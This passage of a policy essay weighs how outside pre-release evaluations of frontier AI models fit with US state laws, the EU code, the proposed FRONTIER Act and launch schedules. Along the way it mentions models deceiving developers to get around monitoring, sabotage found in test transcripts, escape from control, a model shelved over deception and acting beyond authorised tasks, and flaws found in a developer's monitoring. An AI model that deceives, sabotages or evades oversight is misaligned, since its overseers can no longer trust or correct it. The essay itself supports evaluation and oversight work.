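California's release-day report is already required, according to National Law Review. The New York State Legislature gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for its act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the same date for Illinois, though the audits and some other duties start a year later. The firm argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

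All three states accept a system card in place of a separate report, so a short summary from an outside evaluator can serve both the card and the legal report. Suppose the developer needs one hour to write the legally required summary and five hours to write a fuller account of the same test. The fuller account adds four hours of work, because the developer would have spent the first hour anyway.

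The law requires little documentation by release day. A developer has to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which might take one sentence. None of the three laws requires it to publish a registered plan, run logs, transcripts or a full account of each test by then. The requirements may not even cover an alignment audit, because the laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's escape from its developer's control can qualify if it could do that much harm, but a simulated case of sabotage may be too far removed from it.

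A worrying test result doesn't normally trigger a deadline for an incident report either. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. The definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The imaginary team's three cases of sabotage would therefore be excluded.

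Other provisions do make better records useful. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive information from their published reports, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years. A team that lists each redaction as it makes it has already done most of this. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An evaluator's dated notes could help a developer show what it knew when it published a claim.

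#### Twenty business days in Europe

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, before signatories place a model on the market, they have to give the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes an appendix to the code that also requires them to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model.

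Of the adopted texts, only the code gives a figure for testing time. Miclchen quotes Appendix 3.4, which calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to complete all stages of an evaluation when a system is substantially new.

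UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20 business days that AEF-1 uses for new kinds of system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute was repeating an existing test. But 20 business days is also the four-week window in the table, the only one of the three long enough for a standard test.

#### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Members of both parties sponsored the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two House committees the same day.

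Its largest addition is a system of licensed verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one. The verifier would assess whether the company's safety policies, monitoring and fixes were adequate, and report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to recommended fixes, and 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

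The bill would also require the verifier and the developer to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and to show them to the government on request. This comes closer to requiring an audit trail than anything in the three state laws. The requirement would apply to the verifier's assessment, but not automatically to every test that METR or Apollo ran before a release.

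The bill's sections on reporting and verification set no fixed waiting period before release, and most of their deadlines run from the day a report arrives. A verifier would have seven days to file a new report after deciding that changes to a model had invalidated its earlier approval, and that deadline could coincide with a launch. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a finding could stop a release, but routine reports would rarely delay one.

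### What has held releases up

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, then shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The story cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

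*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures Notes, gives three earlier examples of holding a model back for safety. Anthropic first used Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and, by its own choice, had still not released it to the public when the essay was written about four months later. The US government had delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

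One way to tell whether documentation delayed a release is to ask whether the developer would have released the model on time if every document had been finished instantly. OpenAI almost certainly would not have released GPT-6.1 Astra on time, because a complete report would have described the same failures. The other three delays also seem to have resulted from decisions about the models, though outsiders can't rule out that paperwork added a few days.

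The formula can include such delays with an added term for the time the developer takes to fix a problem and repeat the tests. Suppose the light test, on the shorter schedule and with a one-week window, reveals a problem that takes 15 days to fix. The total is 19 days and the delay is 14. Without any writing or review, the delay would still be 13 days, and the team could probably save the one-day difference by writing while the developer's engineers work on the model.

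Careful documentation can indirectly delay a release by revealing a problem. If someone reads the transcripts, finds sabotage and persuades the developer to wait, reading them has served its purpose. A manager who blames the documentation for that delay would have a reason to stop reading transcripts.

The public record probably understates delays caused by paperwork. A company that holds back a model for safety has a reason to announce it, but few would announce that a launch slipped because lawyers were still reviewing the documentation. In November 2026 OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Extra tests, fixes and documents could all contribute to that. Missing paperwork doesn't always stop a launch, though, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card.

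### Testing an earlier checkpoint

An outside team can do most of its testing on an earlier checkpoint and use the final window to check whether the results still hold. For example, it could spend ten days on a standard test before the window opens, then three days repeating the most important parts on the final model. Adding a day for writing and a day for review, it would still finish within a one-week window. Running the full test on the final model instead would delay the release by seven days.

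Testing early also has benefits beyond the schedule. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that before release, a company can misuse a model internally, a misaligned model can do harm inside the company, and someone can steal the model. UK AISI suggested in 2024 that evaluators test when risk is likely to rise, such as when a model in training passes the previous state of the art or a released model gets new tools. All three states exclude access for evaluation from their legal definition of deploying a model, so an early test does not trigger the release-day report.

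However, the final model may behave differently from the earlier version, and a short repeat of the tests could easily miss rare changes. If the final model sabotages 1% of its runs, 100 new runs have a 37% chance of showing no sabotage. The team could report that it found no large change in the final model, but not that the earlier results applied in full. If the two versions did differ, the team would have to choose between a much longer test and a weaker conclusion.

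Developers may also hesitate to show outsiders a model months before launch, because competitors would learn what was coming if it leaked. They would have to support the testers while still training the model, and might spend time discussing flaws that later training would have removed.

Outsiders could instead examine the training run. Apollo Research argues that independent evaluators could pool expertise in detecting scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, and spread the research effort across several developers. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn, and says that sharing the effort works only if such reviews become normal practice rather than an arrangement with one cooperative company.

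### A minimum waiting period

A rule could require developers to wait a fixed time between giving outside evaluators the final model and releasing it. With a 20-day minimum, the standard test on the shorter schedule would leave eight days to spare, so the evaluator could spend a day on records without losing a day of testing. If a developer wants to allow more time, the rule would also protect it from competitors that don't.

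The delay would often be shorter than the waiting period. If a developer needs 15 working days to prepare the launch anyway, a 20-day minimum delays the release by five. A developer that could launch the next day would be delayed by nearly all 20.

Delaying a release by even a day can be expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year. Each day of delay would postpone about $2.7 million in revenue, and four weeks would postpone about $77 million. The developer might recover much of that later, but not if its customers had signed contracts with a competitor in the meantime. A team of four evaluators paid $1,000 a day each would cost $4,000 a day, so hiring more people to write and review in parallel would be much cheaper than delaying the launch.

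Concern about competition has already shortened one proposed period for government access to models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he withdrew that draft after raising concerns that it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese models. The concern was reportedly the president's, but developers have reason to share it, because even a rule that covers every American company leaves them all waiting while foreign competitors release models.

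Trump's AI executive order doesn't set a minimum waiting period. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes a voluntary framework with no licensing requirement. But *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the order is a licensing system in practice because developers of relevant models can't realistically refuse.

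The order's longest window, 30 calendar days, contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the same as the EU code's figure. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that this is enough time to test a model's hacking abilities. Government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and fixes take time to roll out. The center's concern is mostly about the formula's time for review and repairs.

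A fixed testing period also needs a rule for when it restarts. If every new checkpoint started another 20 days, a developer that found a problem on day 18 would have a reason not to fix it. If the period never restarted, a developer could give outsiders an unfinished model and change it substantially before release. One compromise would be to require a few days of repeat testing after a small safety fix, and the full period only after a major change.

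#### Waiting while the developer uses the model

AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down its own use of the model and its work on the next one. The author's main worry is that a misaligned model will help build its successors inside the company and shape their goals. By the time anyone tests a successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene. A longer delay also widens the gap between what the company can use and what everyone else knows about.

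The author leans toward faster release but is "far from confident" and accepts several arguments for delay. Delay probably reduces the short-term risk that someone will use a model to build a weapon or attack computer systems. Early release also helps competitors do AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest drawback of public deployment. Delaying releases might also be a first step toward slowing development.

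The objection is strongest for long delays. A company that has used a model internally for four months has had plenty of time to let outsiders test it, and another 20 days at the end would do little about risks that have already arisen. For a short delay, the benefit of a proper test may well outweigh the harm from a slightly wider gap. A better rule might start the testing period at the first extensive internal use, so that outsiders could test the model before the company relied on it for research.

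Regulators could also limit the wait to models that are more likely to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models near or past a dangerous level of capability. With tiers like UK AISI's, every new model might get a week of light tests, and only those with worrying results would wait for a standard test. However, a light test may miss the problem, as UK AISI noted.

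### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator can build on earlier work when a new model is ready. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The quarterly report's due date would not depend on when the developer launched a model, so writing and reviewing it would not delay a release.

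Other high-stakes industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production, already use on-site inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators inside an AI company can follow up unexpected findings more easily and discover weaknesses before they cause an incident. The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in its monitoring that a pre-release test of the model alone would probably have missed.

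Continuous assessment takes more staff time and can cause delays. One evaluator working full time at a developer for a year spends about 2,080 hours, more than five times the 384 hours that a team of four spends over four three-day windows. The developer's employees also have to answer questions and arrange access, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says may slow or displace their other work. It suggests appointing a dedicated liaison to reduce the burden. Developers also worry about protecting secrets, and extra security can slow the assessment.

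A quarterly report may be outdated when a model comes out. If releases fall at random times, the latest report will be six and a half weeks old on average. It might describe the company's monitoring well but omit the new model. The developer would still need a short test of that model and a summary for the system card, though an evaluator who already knew the systems could do both faster.

It is also unclear how soon continuous assessment will be available. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. At OpenAI, Apollo's pilot is due to last four months and Transluce's six weeks. Where continuous work isn't yet feasible, the paper recommends periodic reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure. Such a review could still conflict with a launch if the two fell in the same month.

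### Publishing after release

For the developer, the simplest way to avoid a delay is to publish the full report after release. In the table, changing the schedule shortens the standard test from 22 days to 12. Writing the plan earlier saves two days, and leaving the full report and its review until after release saves the other eight.

UK AISI worked this way with its sabotage tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also separate an audit from its publication. They give a developer 30 days after it receives the audit report to publish a redacted copy.

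If the full report comes out after the release, outsiders can't use it to argue against releasing the model. Customers may also have built products on the model by then. If the report describes a serious problem, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but withdrawal is much harder once people depend on it. Withdrawal may be impossible if anyone can download the model's weights.

Evaluators also have less leverage after the launch, because the developer no longer needs anything from them. Both the developer's reviewers and the evaluators may be busy with the next model, so a report without a deadline can easily take months. The contract could cover the cost of writing the report, require publication within 30 days of release, and let the evaluator say publicly if the developer's review was delaying it.

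Publishing later works only if the team has already done the checks that the release decision depends on. Suppose the team has 14 flagged transcripts and has read five when its summary is due. It can publish the full description of its methods the following month, but it should read the other nine transcripts before the launch or tell the developer that it hasn't.
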